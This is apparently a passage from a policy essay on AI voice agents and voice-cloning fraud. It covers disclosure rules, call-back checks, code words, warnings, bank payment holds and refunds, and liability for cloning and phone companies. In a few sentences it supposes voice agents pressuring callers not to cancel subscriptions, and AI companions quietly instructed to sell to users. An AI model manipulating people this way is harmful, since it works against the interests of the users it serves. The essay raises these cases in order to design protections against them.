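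People seem to dislike the idea of AI callers. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a political campaign's plan to contact them. The plan used either a human or an AI chatbot, and aimed either to inform people or to persuade them. People found contact by AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it. Willingness to take part was the only one of the six measures that wasn't consistently worse for AI.

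That exception is a reason to doubt that disclosure would make almost everyone hang up. But the participants were imagining a chatbot, and it is easier to agree to a conversation in a survey than to have one when the phone rings at a bad time.

The same experiment suggests that disclosing the purpose of a contact would be more useful. People gave lower ratings on nearly every measure when the contact was openly trying to persuade them, whether it was a human or an AI. A rule could require a voice agent to state who it works for and what it is trying to achieve, for example that its operator earns money if the customer renews. This would also help users of AI companions, who may not know that the companion has instructions to sell them something.

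Disclosure could also help fraudsters who use voice agents. If lawful AI callers always identify themselves, people may start to assume that any caller who doesn't is human. This risk is a reason to teach people that a caller who discloses nothing may still be an AI. It is a weak argument for letting companies hide their voice agents, since people may want to know what they are talking to even if knowing doesn't change their decision.

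### What the person called can do

The most dependable check on a caller's identity is to hang up and ring back on a known number. Someone who dials the number on their bank card will almost always reach the bank, however convincing the first caller sounded. The check also works against human fraudsters. It doesn't protect against manipulation by a genuine caller, such as a salesman who works for the broadband company, because calling back would only confirm his identity.

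The number people use to check a caller's claims has to come from a source the caller doesn't control. In the government-impersonation test by Yu and colleagues, most of the older people who phoned the invented agency themselves were taken in. They had called a number supplied by the researchers.

Fraudsters who imitate a relative often give a reason why nobody can ring back, such as a broken phone or an arrest. Families can agree on a code word in advance, as the FBI recommends. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice from a video still won't know a word that she has never said in public. If the family has no code word, a question about something private may work, provided the answer isn't on social media.

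Controlled trials of code words are hard to find, and code words may work less well in practice than in theory. A frightened parent may forget to ask, or the caller may claim to be too upset to remember. Asking can also feel cruel if the emergency might be real, and in the interviews for *Hello, It's Me*, people kept quiet about a strange voice even when there was no emergency. Researchers could test part of this without frightening anyone. They could ask half of a group of families to choose a code word and then, some months later, have a relative ring with an unusual but harmless request to see who asks for the code word.

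The evidence for warnings is better. In the simulated calls by Figueiredo and colleagues, far fewer people gave away information after a strong warning, though the warning came only minutes before the calls. Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues left a longer gap in an older field experiment, *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014). They warned people whom telephone fraudsters had already cheated, and two or four weeks later a research assistant who had worked in telemarketing phoned them with a mock scam.

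Some of the people called had heard a warning about the same scam, and others had heard one about a different scam. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer outright. The matching warning produced more outright refusals, but it lost some of its effect between the second and fourth weeks, while the other warning did not. This supports repeating warnings and covering more than one kind of scam. The caller was a human with a fixed sales pitch, so a voice agent that can answer doubts might overcome a warning more often.

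### Banks and payments

A bank can still stop the fraud after the caller has persuaded the victim. It doesn't need to know whether the voice was synthetic, because an unusual payment to a new account is suspicious either way. Delaying the payment also removes the urgency that many scams rely on and gives the victim time to call a relative.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four working days, instead of one, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A hold can also delay an honest payment, such as the deposit on a house. Banks could delay fewer honest payments by holding only large first payments to new recipients.

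If automated scam calls earn as little as Heiding and colleagues estimate, a delay that stopped only half the payments would eliminate the profit, except in scams that take more from each victim.

British rules that took effect in October 2024 require banks to refund customers who are tricked into transferring money within the UK, for example by a caller who claims to be from the tax office. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look more closely at who opens accounts with it.

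Even after a refund, the criminal may still have the money. Critics of such rules also worry that customers will take less care if they expect to get their money back. The British rules partly address this by letting banks refuse refunds to customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. The rules don't cover transfers abroad, so they would not have helped a British victim of a scam like the one that sent Massimo Moratti's money to the Netherlands.

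American law mainly protects people against transfers they did not authorise, so it does not protect most people who were persuaded by a caller to pay. Federal work on this problem is at an early stage, and a working group on payment fraud and scams held its first round table in July 2026, according to the FCC (2026).

### The case for stricter rules, and who would pay for them

Most existing penalties fall on the caller, who may be anonymous or abroad. Stricter rules could instead apply to the companies whose services fraudsters need, because regulators can find those companies. Governments could require every cloning service to verify the speaker's consent, hold phone companies responsible when they carelessly assign attestation levels to calls, and make banks share the cost of successful scams. These companies also earn money from services that fraudsters use, so it is arguably fair for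 them to bear some of the cost.

The case is strongest for consent checks on voice cloning. An honest customer can usually have the speaker complete the check in a minute, while someone cloning a stranger's voice from a video can't easily pass it. People who have already lost their speech and can supply only old recordings would need an exception. A clinic or family member could confirm their identity instead.

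Rules that apply to all synthetic voices would do more damage to legitimate uses. For example, a law requiring written consent for every call would probably have kept the bowel-cancer screening agent from calling many of its patients, whom the health system could hardly reach by email. A ban on undisclosed synthetic voices would be awkward for disabled people who type what they want to say, because they would have to begin every call to a shop by explaining the voice. The FCC recognised this in its 2024 proposal, which paired disclosure with protection for people who need AI to use the phone.

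A less visible drawback of strict liability is that phone companies will block too many legitimate calls, since they face a fine for every fraudulent call they carry but no penalty for blocking a legitimate one. Small businesses and callers from abroad would probably suffer most, because their calls more often arrive without a signature. Regulators could limit the harm by requiring phone companies to notify callers they block and to restore service quickly after a mistake.

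In customer service, the customer usually makes the call, so consent rules for outgoing calls don't apply. Few people would object to a voice agent that changes a delivery date, but the same agent could pressure someone who calls to cancel a subscription into keeping it. Disclosure at the start of that call would do little for the customer. A rule that the agent must carry out a cancellation when asked would protect them better.
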